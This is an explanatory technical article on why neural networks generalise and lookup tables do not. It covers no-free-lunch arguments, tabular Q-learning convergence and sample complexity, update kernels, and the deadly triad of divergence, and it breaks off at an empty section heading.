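# Why neural networks generalise and lookup tables do not: inductive bias in deep learning and tabular Q-learning

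## Why data alone cannot settle unseen cases

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which a program works out how to do a task from examples or trial and error, rather than from rules written by a programmer. In supervised learning, its simplest form, each example pairs an input with a correct output, called a label. For instance, the input might be an image of a handwritten letter and the label the name of that letter. These pairs are the training data. The learner is the whole procedure that runs on the data, and it returns a function that assigns an output to every possible input. The function fits the training data if it reproduces the labels.

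A program that reads handwriting has to work on images that differ from every image in its training data. Generalisation is good performance on inputs, or in environments, that were not in the training data. Researchers usually measure it on a test set of labelled examples kept back from training. A common statistic is the generalisation gap, which Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define for supervised learning as the average error on the test data minus the average error on the training data. They recommend reading it alongside the test score, never instead of it, because a program that guesses at random does equally badly on both sets and so has a gap of zero.

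Training data constrain the function only at the inputs they contain. Functions that fit the data equally well can give different answers at other inputs, and the learner has to end up with one of them. Inductive bias is whatever makes the learner prefer one of these functions over another. It may be an explicit rule set by the designer or a side effect of how the program represents functions or searches through them.

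### Counting the functions that fit

Suppose a yes/no decision depends on a form with seven tick-boxes. There are $2^7 = 128$ ways to fill in the form. A function assigns yes or no to each of them, so there are $2^{128}$ possible functions, about $3 \times 10^{38}$. If the learner sees the correct decision for 64 of the forms, a function that fits must match those decisions but can give either answer for each of the other 64. That leaves $2^{64}$ functions, about $2 \times 10^{19}$.

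For any form outside the training data, each fitting function that outputs yes has a twin that outputs no on that form and agrees with it everywhere else. The twin fits too, because the two differ only on a form that has no label. So exactly half of the fitting functions, $2^{63}$ of them, output yes on that form, and the other half output no. More labels reduce the number of fitting functions, but the split on each unlabelled form stays even. After 127 labels, only two functions remain, and they give different outputs for the last form.

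Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, used this system with 64 inputs for training and 64 for testing. Their baseline was an unbiased learner, which picks uniformly at random among the functions that fit the training data. It does no better than chance, getting 32 of the 64 test inputs right on average. The neural networks they trained on the same 64 labels made far fewer errors when the target function was simple. Since the labels were the same, the difference must come from the networks themselves.

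*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives the count for any finite task. If there are $n$ possible inputs, $k$ possible outputs and $m$ labelled inputs, then $k^{n-m}$ functions fit the labels, and at any unlabelled input exactly $k^{n-m-1}$ of them give each possible output. So someone who starts by considering every function equally likely, and updates on the labels by the rules of probability, still gives each output a probability of $1/k$ at every unlabelled input.

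Their worked example uses the whole numbers from 0 to 18 as both inputs and outputs, with arithmetic that wraps round at 19 as a clock's does at 12. The learner observes that 4 goes to 4, 8 goes to 8 and 11 goes to 11. Most people would guess that 0 goes to 0, from the function $f(x) = x$. But $x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$ also fits all three observations, and it sends 0 to 9. In all, $19^{16}$ functions fit, about 288 quintillion, and equal numbers of them send 0 to each of the nineteen possible outputs.

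Learning theory gives some support for restricting the learner to a small set of functions, since a function from a small set that fits well will probably do about as well on test data as on training data. But the set still has to be chosen. In this arithmetic there are 361 straight lines $a_1x + a_0$ and just as many cubics $x^3 - 4x^2 + a_1x + a_0$. The cubics include the odd-looking function above but not $f(x) = x$. Which set does better depends on whether the truth is $f(x) = x$ or the cubic, and nothing in the three observations favours the lines. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that a preference for low-degree polynomials isn't safe in general either, because it does terribly on a function as plain as "round down to a multiple of ten".

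### No free lunch

These counts are small instances of the no-free-lunch theorems. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) prove a short version in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*. If there are $k$ possible labels, every learner gets a fraction $(k-1)/k$ of unseen inputs wrong on average over all possible functions, weighted equally. For yes/no questions that is half. In the best-known version, *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, David Wolpert (1996) showed that for any two learning algorithms there are, loosely speaking, as many targets on which the first has the lower expected error outside the training set as targets on which the second does. This holds even when the first is cross-validation, which chooses among methods by their scores on held-back data, and the second deliberately chooses the method with the worst score. The reference site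 *No Free Lunch Theorems* traces the philosophical point to David Hume, who argued in 1739–40 that repeated experience gives no reason to infer anything about objects beyond that experience.

Some learners can still be better than others in practice, because real-world functions need not all be equally likely. The average gives every function the same weight, and that assumption alone makes the labels uninformative about unseen cases. Lattimore and Hutter illustrate this with the colour of the sky. Under the uniform assumption, even after a thousand years of blue skies, tomorrow's sky is as likely to be green as blue.

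There is also direct evidence that real labels are not drawn uniformly at random. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, use the fact that random data can almost never be compressed. The probability that some program shorter by $k$ bits reproduces a uniformly random string is at most $2^{1-k}$, so saving even a hundred bits is extremely unlikely. They compressed the labels of real datasets with trained networks. If a network predicts the labels well, little needs to be stored beyond the network itself and corrections to its errors. For most of the tabular datasets they tried, and for two standard collections of small photographs, the compressed labels were well below the size that random labels would need. This rules out a uniform draw for those tasks with very high confidence. It does not identify the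 right bias for the next task, and Lattimore and Hutter note that all learners also perform equally well on average under some non-uniform distributions with the right symmetries.

A learner cannot get its bias from earlier problems alone, because the same count applies one level up, as Ebtekar and colleagues show. If each past problem, fully solved, is a single data point, every possible function remains open for the next problem, in equal numbers. Their evolutionary version of the argument uses an imagined huge population of creatures, each born computing one fixed function, which die when they answer wrongly. After three days of tests on 4, 8 and 11, the survivors all answer those inputs correctly. On the fourth day, with a new input, they survive no more often than chance unless some functions were more common than others in the original population.

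Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2022) reach a milder conclusion. They argue that the theorems treat learning algorithms as working from data alone, whereas many standard algorithms also take a model, which carries the bias, so the algorithm can be justified relative to that model. This is compatible with the position of Ebtekar and colleagues, who ask what could justify the model. Anyone trying to explain a particular learner mainly needs to establish two facts: which bias it has and whether that bias suits the tasks people give it.

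### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning poses the same problem in a setting where nobody supplies correct answers. *Reinforcement Learning* (Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, 1996) describes the basic cycle. A program, called the agent, observes the current state of its environment, chooses an action, and receives a new state and a reward, which is a number that measures how well it is doing. In the paper's example, an agent in state 65 takes action 2, earns 7 units and arrives in state 15. There it takes action 1, loses 4 units and returns to state 65. It takes action 2 again, but this time earns 5 units and arrives in state 44. The results differ because the environment can be random, though the probabilities behind it stay fixed. The agent is never told which action would have been best in the long run.

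A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state. The usual measure of a policy is its expected total discounted reward, $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is at least 0 and less than 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as the same reward now. The choice of $\gamma$ can change which behaviour is best. Kaelbling and colleagues give an example with three routes, worth 16.2, 59.0 and 58.5 at $\gamma = 0.9$, where the second is best. At $\gamma = 0.2$ the first is best, because its reward comes soonest.

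The Q-value of an action in a state is the total discounted reward to expect after taking that action there and acting well from then on. Written out,

$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s') \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a').$$

Here $R(s,a)$ is the expected immediate reward for action $a$ in state $s$, and $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that the next state is $s'$. Taking the maximum assumes that the agent chooses the best action in every later state. An agent that knew the Q-values could take the action with the highest one in each state, without further planning. Q-learning estimates these values from experience by moving each estimate towards the reward received plus the discounted best estimate for the next state.

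An agent may reach a state it has never visited in an environment it knows, or it may enter a new environment. Kirk and colleagues observe that much research trained and tested agents in the same environment, which gives no information about how they perform in a new one. To study this, researchers vary the environment between episodes, which are runs from a starting state to an end. Each episode has a context, such as the seed of a random number generator, that stays fixed until the episode ends. In Procgen, a suite of video games from OpenAI, the seed determines which level is generated, and levels of the same game share rules but differ in layout. In the standard test, researchers train an agent on 200 levels for 25 million steps and then score it on the full range of levels. The generalisation gap in this setting is the average reward on the training levels minus the average on the full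 range.

The counting problem also applies here. One can easily design a family of environments in which the training levels give no information about the others, and Kirk and colleagues conclude that success requires further assumptions about what the levels have in common.

### A table or a set of shared parameters

The simplest way for a learner to store what it has learned is a table with one entry for each case. For the seven-box form, the table has 128 entries. The training data fill 64 of them, and the other 64 keep their starting values. This is technically an inductive bias, a preference for the default answer wherever data are missing, but the default does not depend on the data. In reinforcement learning, the table has an entry for each pair of state and action. *Towards a Theory of Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Chaudhry and Ren's notes on a lecture by the computer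 scientist Sham Kakade, describes this tabular case as involving no generalisation. A table can still work for a small maze, where the agent can reach every square and try every move, but it is hopeless for Go, because no agent will ever see more than a tiny fraction of the possible positions.

The alternative is to compute each answer from parameters that all the cases share, so that the labels for seen cases also affect the answers for unseen ones. In reinforcement learning this is called function approximation. The straight lines from the earlier example are a simple case. A line has two parameters, so the labels at 4 and 8 determine both, and therefore the output at each of the other seventeen inputs. All seventeen outputs are right if the truth is $f(x) = x$, but sixteen are wrong if it is the cubic.

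A neural network is a function of this kind with many parameters, and it consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The network uses the same weights for every input. Training usually starts from random weights and uses gradient descent to reduce a loss function $L$, which measures how far the outputs are from the labels. At each step, the program uses calculus to find the gradient $\nabla L$, the direction in which the loss rises fastest as the weights $\theta$ change. It then moves the weights a small step the opposite way, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$, where $\eta$ sets the step size. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD)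 estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time, so each step takes little computation.

A line has too few parameters to fit most data, but a network often has far more parameters than there are examples. The networks that Mingard and colleagues trained on 64 labels had ten layers of forty units, and so more than ten thousand parameters. They could represent any yes/no function on the 128 inputs. A large enough network can approximate practically any function, and people often cite theorems to this effect to explain the success of neural networks. Ebtekar and colleagues object that the same is true of a histogram, which is only a table with one entry for each interval of the input. Since the network and the table can both fit anything, this ability does not determine which of the fitting functions each will arrive at.

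## Tabular Q-learning and the data it needs

Tabular Q-learning stores its current Q-value estimates in a table with $SA$ entries for $S$ states and $A$ actions. Christopher Watkins introduced the algorithm in his 1989 thesis. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, gave a detailed proof that the estimates converge to the true Q-values under certain conditions.

The designer sets the initial values. After that, the agent repeats one operation. In state $s$ it takes action $a$, receives reward $r$, arrives in state $s'$, and changes a single entry:

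$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right].$$

Every other entry stays as it was. The step size $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves from its old value towards the target (the quantity in square brackets). Using the table's own estimate for the next state in the target is called bootstrapping. It lets the agent learn from each step without waiting for the episode to end or first building a model of the environment.

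### A corridor worked by hand

An agent can move left or right in a corridor of four squares, numbered 1 to 4 from left to right. Moving left from square 1 leaves it where it is. Entering square 4 earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and every other move earns nothing. The table therefore has six entries, two for each of the first three squares. All six start at 0, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, and the agent walks straight to the right three times.

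| | Square 1, right | Square 2, right | Square 3, right | Left, squares 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| After walk 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0, 0, 0 |
| After walk 2 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 | 0, 0, 0 |
| After walk 3 | 0.101 | 0.45 | 0.875 | 0, 0, 0 |
| True Q-value | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.729, 0.729, 0.81 |

On the first walk, the moves from squares 1 and 2 change nothing, because the reward is 0 and so are the estimates for the next square. The move from square 3 has a target of 1, so its entry rises halfway, from 0 to 0.5. On the second walk, the target for moving right from square 2 is $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$, and the entry rises to 0.225. The effect of the reward reaches square 1 only on the third walk.

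The entries for moving left are still 0, although their true values are well above that. They would still be 0 after a million walks to the right. In this corridor the error does no harm, since moving right is the better choice. But if moving left from square 1 opened a door to a reward of 10, an agent that only walked right would never discover it.

### When the estimates converge

Watkins and Dayan proved that every entry in the table converges to its true Q-value with probability 1 under certain conditions. The sets of states and actions must be finite, and the rewards must be bounded. The agent must try every action in every state infinitely often, which rules out the neglect described above, but the experiences can come in any order and need not form a continuous path. For each state-action pair, the step sizes on successive visits must add up to infinity, so that the estimate can move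 any distance, and their squares must have a finite sum, so that random fluctuations die out. The sequence 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meets both requirements. A fixed step size of 0.5 fails the second, but this does not matter in the corridor because nothing there is random.

The proof uses an imaginary card game. Each experience has its own card, which lists the state, action, reward, next state and step size. The cards are stacked in order with the latest on top, and the bottom card holds the table's initial values. Starting from a given state and action, the player turns over cards from the top until one matches that pair, then flips a coin that lands heads with probability equal to the card's step size. On heads, the player collects the reward on the card, moves to its next state, chooses an action there and continues with only the cards below. On tails, the player discards the card and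 keeps searching. If the player reaches the bottom card, they collect the initial value for the current pair and the game ends.

Watkins and Dayan show that the table's entries are exactly the discounted values of playing this game optimally. As cards for every pair accumulate, the frequencies and rewards in the game approach those of the real environment, so the values do too. If the agent has never tried a pair, the search finds no matching card, reaches the bottom of the deck and returns the initial value, however many cards describe other pairs.

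For random environments, Watkins and Dayan argue that no method could guarantee an optimal policy under a weaker condition on visits. But the theorem doesn't bound how long convergence takes. Kaelbling and colleagues call such guarantees "reassuring, but useless in practical terms", since an agent that quickly reaches 99% of the best performance may be better than one that eventually reaches 100%. They also note that the theory assumes a computer can list all the states and store them in memory.

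### How many samples a table needs

Sample complexity is the number of experiences a learner needs to reach a stated accuracy. The cleanest results assume a simulator that can start from any state, try any action and return a random next state. This removes the problem of getting to remote states. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, collect the main results for rewards between 0 and 1, which make every Q-value at most $1/(1-\gamma)$. The best possible order for a total error of at most $\varepsilon$ in every state is

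$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2},$$

ignoring constants and logarithms. A simple method achieves it: sample every pair equally often, record how frequently each next state follows, and compute the best policy for the environment described by those frequencies. No algorithm can do better in the worst case.

A small example explains the powers in this formula. In state 1 the agent earns 1 per step and stays there with probability $p$. Otherwise it moves to state 2, where it earns nothing forever. The value of state 1 is $1/(1-\gamma p)$. Chen and colleagues compare two versions whose values differ by more than $2\varepsilon$, so no single estimate can be within $\varepsilon$ of both. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the chances of staying are about 96.3% and 96.7%, and the values are about 7.5 and 7.73. The learner has to tell these two chances apart by counting how often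 the agent stays in state 1.

In general, the chance of leaving is of order $1-\gamma$, and a difference of order $\delta = (1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon$ in the chance of staying is enough to separate the values, because the difference compounds over many steps. Detecting a difference $\delta$ in the frequency of an event with probability $1-p$ takes about $(1-p)/\delta^2$ samples, so

$$N \approx \frac{1-p}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{1-\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2} = \frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}.$$

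That is the number of samples needed for a single state-action pair. The factor $SA$ comes from a larger family of environments. In the baseline, the same action is best in every state. Each other environment in the family changes one state so that a different action is slightly better there. The learner must check every pair for such a change, and samples from one pair barely help with the others.

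Plain Q-learning needs more. Li, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?*, proved that its sample complexity is of order

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2}$$

when there are at least two actions. The proof that the fourth power is unavoidable uses an environment with only four states and two actions. It covers constant step sizes and ones that shrink like $1/(1+(1-\gamma)t)$, where $t$ counts the updates. Step sizes matter a great deal here. The guarantee that Li and colleagues list for the simple choice $1/t$, from a 2003 analysis by Even-Dar and Mansour, contains an extra factor of $2^{1/(1-\gamma)}$. This is 1,024 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and about $10^{30}$ at $\gamma = 0.99$, even though this choice satisfies the step-size conditions of the convergence theorem.

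The extra power of $1/(1-\gamma)$ reflects overestimation. Suppose two actions are both truly worth 0, and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low, independently of the other. Each estimate is right on average, but the larger of the two is 1 in three cases out of four and −1 in the fourth, so its average is 0.5. With four actions the average is 0.875. The update rule puts this maximum into the target, and the error spreads to the entries for earlier states. With a single action there is no maximum to take, and Li and colleagues show that the algorithm then achieves the best possible order. They also cite Martin Wainwright's modified version of Q-learning, which reduces the noise in the targets and achieves the best order with any number of actions. Better algorithms can therefore remove the fourth power, but the factor $SA$ remains in all of them.

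Without a simulator, the agent has to reach each state by acting. If it follows a fixed exploratory policy and spends a share $\mu_{\min}$ of its steps on the least-visited state-action pair, Chen and colleagues give the main term in the number of steps Q-learning needs as $1/(\mu_{\min}(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2)$. At best, the visits are spread evenly, so $\mu_{\min} = 1/(SA)$ and the number of steps is of the same order as with a simulator. Otherwise, the least-visited pair determines how many steps are needed, however accurate the agent's estimates for the other pairs are.

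Many tasks end after a fixed number of steps $H$, with no discounting. For these tasks, *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023) counts the episodes needed to find a policy whose expected total reward, averaged over starting states, is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. The best possible order is $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, according to Steier's survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Each episode has $H$ steps, so this is $SAH^4/\varepsilon^2$ steps, the same order that Chen and colleagues give for a simulator. They give $SAH^5/\varepsilon^2$ for Q-learning. These results allow the environment's probabilities to change from one step to the next, so the table needs a separate entry for each state-action pair at each step.

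### A grid with ten items

Suppose an agent has to collect 10 items on a 10 by 10 grid. Each state must record the agent's position and which items remain. There are 100 positions and $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations of remaining items, which makes 102,400 states. With 4 actions per state, the table has 409,600 entries.

At $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the best possible order is about $4 \times 10^{10}$ samples, and the order for plain Q-learning is about $4 \times 10^{11}$. For ten-step episodes, the finite-horizon order is about $4 \times 10^{10}$ episodes, or $4 \times 10^{11}$ steps. A discount factor of 0.9 is rather low for this task, because crossing the grid from corner to corner takes 18 moves, and a reward 18 steps away counts only 15% as much as one now. At $\gamma = 0.99$ it counts 83% as much, but the two discounted orders grow to about $4 \times 10^{13}$ and $4 \times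 10^{15}$.

These figures describe how the number of samples needed grows, and a particular task may require far more or fewer. The formulas leave out constants, which may be small. In the two-state example, the formula gives 100,000 samples per pair, but the proof shows only that 300 are too few. The formulas also describe the worst case, in which the next state is random.

If moves on the grid are deterministic, 409,600 samples, one for each state-action pair, fully describe the environment and are enough to plan perfectly. Q-learning would need more, because each update carries information about rewards back only one step. With a step size of 1 and one update of every entry per sweep, the largest error shrinks by at least a tenth each sweep at $\gamma = 0.9$. Reducing the error from 10 to 0.1 therefore takes at most 44 sweeps, or about 18 million samples.

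Removing the randomness therefore greatly reduces the data needed, but the learner still has to sample every pair at least once. Each additional item doubles the number of pairs, and with 20 items the table would have more than 400 million entries.

### What happens on a new map

If the map varies between episodes and the positions of the walls and items affect which action is best, the state must also record which map the agent is on. Each new map adds 102,400 states and 409,600 entries. With 200 maps, the number of training levels in the standard Procgen test, the table has about 82 million entries. The agent must learn the entries for each map from scratch, even after training on the other 199.

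On an unseen map, every table entry still has its initial value. If the initial values are all equal, the four actions are tied in every state, and the agent's first moves depend only on how the program breaks ties. The agent may have learned to walk towards the nearest item on all 200 maps, but that knowledge is stored as millions of separate numbers, none of which is for a state on the new map. Training on every possible map is infeasible because there are about 17 trillion of them, even if the maps differ only in which 10 of the 100 squares hold items.

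The agent can still learn on the new map once it starts moving there. As in the corridor, bootstrapping will carry the effects of rewards from each visited state back to the one before it. But this happens only along moves the agent has made, and none of them connect the new map to the old ones.

### The assumptions a designer builds in

A table has little inductive bias beyond its default values and the designer's choice of what counts as a state. The update rule makes no use of similarities between states, such as two squares being next to each other or two maps looking alike, so the agent would learn exactly as before if someone renamed all the states at random. But the designer has to define the states before learning begins, and that decision determines which experiences the table pools.

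If the state leaves out the map, the agent uses the same table entry for the same square on every map. Adding an irrelevant detail, such as the colour of the floor, has the opposite effect. With five colours, the table becomes five times as large and the agent has to learn everything once per colour. A designer who leaves out the colour is assuming that it does not affect rewards or transitions. That assumption covers cases the agent has not seen, and it comes from the designer, not from the data.

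Designers can go further and deliberately merge states. Suppose the three squares of the corridor become a single state, "in the corridor", with two entries. The first walk to the right raises the entry for moving right to 0.5 and leaves the entry for moving left at 0. After that one episode, an agent that takes the action with the higher entry walks right from every square, including any squares added to the corridor later. On the grid, the state could be the horizontal and vertical offset to the nearest remaining item. There are at most 361 combinations, so 1,444 entries replace the 409,600, and they apply to every new map.

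The merged table generalises because the designer has treated certain situations as equivalent, and it fails where they are not. For example, a wall may stand between the agent and the nearest item, or taking the nearest item first may make the whole route longer. *The Asymptotic Convergence-Rate of Q-learning*, a theoretical analysis from 1997, extends its convergence results to merged states, but the values a merged table converges to can still be wrong. If moving right earns 1 in one square and 0 in another, and each move ends the episode, an entry shared by the two squares settles at 0.5 when the agent visits them equally often, which is wrong for both. If the agent visits the first square three times as often as the second, the entry settles at 0.75, so the learned value depends on how often the agent visits each square.

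Initial values also build in assumptions. In the corridor they were all 0. If they had been 10, the first move right from square 1 would have lowered its entry to 9.5, while the entry for moving left, which was untried, would have stayed at 10. An agent that takes the action with the highest entry would then try moving left on its next visit to that square. High initial values thus make the agent explore, while low ones tend to keep it on the first route that leads to a reward. A designer could also give higher initial values to moves that lead towards an item. The agent would then head for items on a map it had never seen, before making any updates, but the designer would have supplied that behaviour.

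Nearly all of a table's inductive bias is visible in its list of states and initial values, because once these are fixed, experience in one state does not directly change the entry for any other.

### Where a table is the right tool

For small problems this independence is an advantage. The convergence theorem applies, an update in one state cannot spoil a good estimate elsewhere, and anyone can inspect the table to see which pairs the agent has tried. The plain 10 by 10 grid without items has 400 entries. At $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the two orders are about $4 \times 10^7$ and $4 \times 10^8$ samples. A simulator running a million steps per second would take 40 seconds to produce the smaller number and just under 7 minutes to produce the larger. For the grid with ten items, it would need about 11 hours or 5 days, which may still be acceptable if the map never changes. A physical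 robot making one move per second would need over a year to collect even the smaller number of samples for the plain grid.

When the table is too large or the environment keeps changing, the learner needs a way to learn without collecting separate data for every state-action pair. Steier describes results in which assumptions about the environment's structure replace $SA$ with a smaller quantity. For example, if rewards and transitions are linear in $d$ known features of the state and action, about $d^3H^4/\varepsilon^2$ episodes are enough, however many states there are. With ten features, ten steps per episode and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this is $10^9$ episodes, compared with $4 \times 10^{10}$ for the table of the ten-item grid. The guarantee depends on the linear assumption, and Steier warns against applying it to arbitrary features computed by a deep network. Watkins and Dayan's theorem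 assumes a look-up table, so it does not cover shared parameters either, and they note that Q-learning may fail to converge correctly with other representations.

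## How an update at one state changes predictions at others

A single formula gives the effect of one training step on every prediction, whether the learner uses a table, a straight line or a neural network. Let $f_\theta(x)$ be the prediction for input $x$ with parameters $\theta$. In Q-learning, $x$ is a state-action pair and the prediction is its estimated Q-value. When the learner receives a target $y$ for $x$, its error is $\delta = y - f_\theta(x)$, and one step of gradient descent on $\delta^2/2$ changes the parameters to

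$$\theta' = \theta + \eta\,\delta\,\nabla f_\theta(x).$$

The gradient $\nabla f_\theta(x)$ lists how fast the prediction at $x$ rises as each parameter increases. The prediction at another input $x'$ has its own gradient. A small change in the parameters moves that prediction by the inner product of its gradient and the change, which means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. So, to first order,

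$$f_{\theta'}(x') \approx f_\theta(x') + \eta\,\delta\,K(x,x'), \qquad K(x,x') = \nabla f_\theta(x)\cdot\nabla f_\theta(x').$$

The number $K(x,x')$ is the update kernel. It is zero if the two predictions have no parameters in common, positive if a step that raises one also raises the other, and negative if that step lowers the other. The formula leaves out terms of order $\eta^2$ and is exact when the predictions are linear in the parameters.

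A table has one parameter per entry, so the gradient of an entry's value is 1 for its own parameter and 0 for all others. The kernel is therefore 1 between an entry and itself and 0 between different entries, which makes $K$ the identity matrix and reduces the formula to the tabular update rule. If a designer merges two states, they share a parameter and the kernel between them is 1.

A linear learner can produce values in between. It describes each input $x$ by a fixed list of numbers $\phi(x)$, called features, and predicts $w\cdot\phi(x)$, where $w$ is a list of adjustable weights. The gradient of this prediction with respect to $w$ is $\phi(x)$, so $K(x,x') = \phi(x)\cdot\phi(x')$.

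### An example with three states

Take three states with features A = (1, 0), B = (0.8, 0.6) and C = (0, 1). The kernel is 0.8 between A and B, 0.6 between B and C, and 0 between A and C. All predictions start at 0, the true value of A is 1, and the learner makes one update at A with a step size of 0.5.

| State | Before | Table, after the update | Linear learner, after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
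| A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Interference is the effect, helpful or harmful, of an update at one state on predictions at other states. If the true value of B is 0.8, the linear learner has halved its error there without visiting B. Thrun and Schwartz (1993) describe this benefit in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*: "Generalization replaces costly training experience."

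Now suppose the true value of B is −1, the opposite of A's. The same update raises the error at B from 1 to 1.4. An update at B then lowers its prediction to −0.3, but it also lowers A's from 0.5 to −0.06, which more than undoes the first step. Alternating between A and B, the learner needs 20 rounds to get both predictions within 0.1 of the true values, whereas a table needs 4. By then the prediction for C, which the learner has never visited, has fallen to about −2.8, because the two weights can fit both values exactly only at $w = (1, -3)$. No data supports that prediction, which follows from the features in the same way that two points on a line determine all the others.

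### The kernel of a neural network

In a neural network the gradients depend on the current weights, so training changes the kernel as well as the predictions. For example, let a network with one hidden unit compute $f(x) = a\max(0, wx)$, with both weights equal to 1. The predictions for inputs 1 and 2 are then 1 and 2, and $K(1,2) = 1\times 2 + 1\times 2 = 4$, with one term for each weight. If the label at input 1 is 2 and the step size is 0.1, the formula gives a rise of 0.4 at input 2, from 2 to 2.4. The actual prediction there rises to 2.42, because both weights become 1.1, and $K(1,2)$ grows from 4 to 4.84. At input −1 the unit outputs zero and has zero gradient, so the step does not change the prediction there.

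Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) named the update kernel of a network the *neural tangent kernel*. They proved that as the layers become infinitely wide, the kernel stops depending on the random draw of the initial weights and stays constant throughout training. It then depends only on the network's depth, the non-linear function in its units and the variance of the initial weights. Such a network therefore learns like a linear learner with fixed features, and its designer has determined, before seeing any data, how far each update spreads.

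The result requires a particular scaling of the weights. The survey *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022) shows that with the usual scaling, the initial kernel grows without bound as the width increases. In any network of finite width, the kernel changes during training, so the data affect how much an update at one input changes the prediction at another.

### When an update moves its own target

In supervised learning the labels stay fixed while the learner adjusts. Q-learning with shared parameters uses the same step, but its target is $r + \gamma\max_{a'}Q_\theta(s',a')$, which the learner computes from the parameters it is about to change. Write $x$ for the current state-action pair and $x'$ for the best pair in the next state. The error is $\delta = r + \gamma f_\theta(x') - f_\theta(x)$, and one step changes it, to first order, by

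$$\eta\,\delta\,\left[\gamma K(x,x') - K(x,x)\right].$$

In a table, $K(x,x')$ is 0 when $x$ and $x'$ differ, so the error shrinks. With shared parameters, the error grows whenever $\gamma K(x,x')$ exceeds $K(x,x)$, because the target then moves away faster than the prediction approaches it.

This cannot happen on a single transition between the three states above, whose features all have length 1, but it can when the next state has larger features. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) uses a two-state example due to John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy. The first state has the feature 1 and leads to the second, which has the feature 2, so a single weight $w$ gives them the values $w$ and $2w$. All rewards are 0, so the correct weight is $w = 0$. An update at the first state changes $w$ by $\eta(2\gamma - 1)w$, which pushes it away from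 0 whenever $\gamma$ is above one half. A lecture by Josiah Hanna of the University of Wisconsin–Madison starts from $w = 10$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and a step size of 0.1. The first target is 19.8, so the update raises $w$ to 10.98, which raises the target to 21.74. After a hundred such updates, $w$ is about 115,000.

For a whole dataset, the bracket becomes a matrix, and the errors diverge exactly when that matrix has an eigenvalue with a positive real part, meaning that some combination of errors amplifies itself. *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL* (2023) proves this for very small steps, once the best next actions and the pattern of the kernel have settled. In the two-state example, the matrix is the single number $2\gamma - 1$.

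### Why it takes three ingredients

The weight $w$ diverges if the second state is never updated, but updating that state often enough prevents this. Suppose that each step from the second state ends the episode with probability 0.1 and otherwise returns to the same state. At $\gamma = 0.99$, an update at the second state changes $w$ by $-0.436\,\eta w$ on average, while an update at the first changes it by $+0.98\,\eta w$. An agent that learns from its own visits makes about ten updates at the second state for each one at the first, so $w$ shrinks to 0. If it updates the two states equally often, $w$ still diverges.

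Off-policy learning means learning about one policy from data with another policy's visit frequencies. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto named its combination with function approximation and bootstrapping the "deadly triad". Without function approximation, the kernel is the identity. Without bootstrapping, the targets are actual rewards, which updates cannot change. With on-policy data, the states that supply the targets are themselves corrected often enough to prevent divergence, at least for linear learners. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved in *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation* that a linear learner estimating the value of a fixed policy converges if it updates states along that policy's own trajectory. With one-step bootstrapping, its final error is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the smallest error its features allow, or ten times at $\gamma = 0.9$. They also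 showed that for any other set of visit frequencies, some environment and features make the method diverge.

Q-learning is off-policy because its target assumes the best next action, whatever the agent actually does. Extra capacity does not prevent divergence. Baird (1995), in *Residual Algorithms*, gave an example with seven states and eight weights, which can represent any seven values. All the rewards are 0, yet the estimates diverge when the learner updates every state equally often. SARSA is an on-policy relative of Q-learning whose target uses the action the agent takes next. Gordon, in *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region*, proved that with a linear learner, SARSA's weights may oscillate but stay within a bounded region. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy built a non-linear learner that diverges even on on-policy data, though they call it somewhat contrived.

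### How often deep Q-learning diverges

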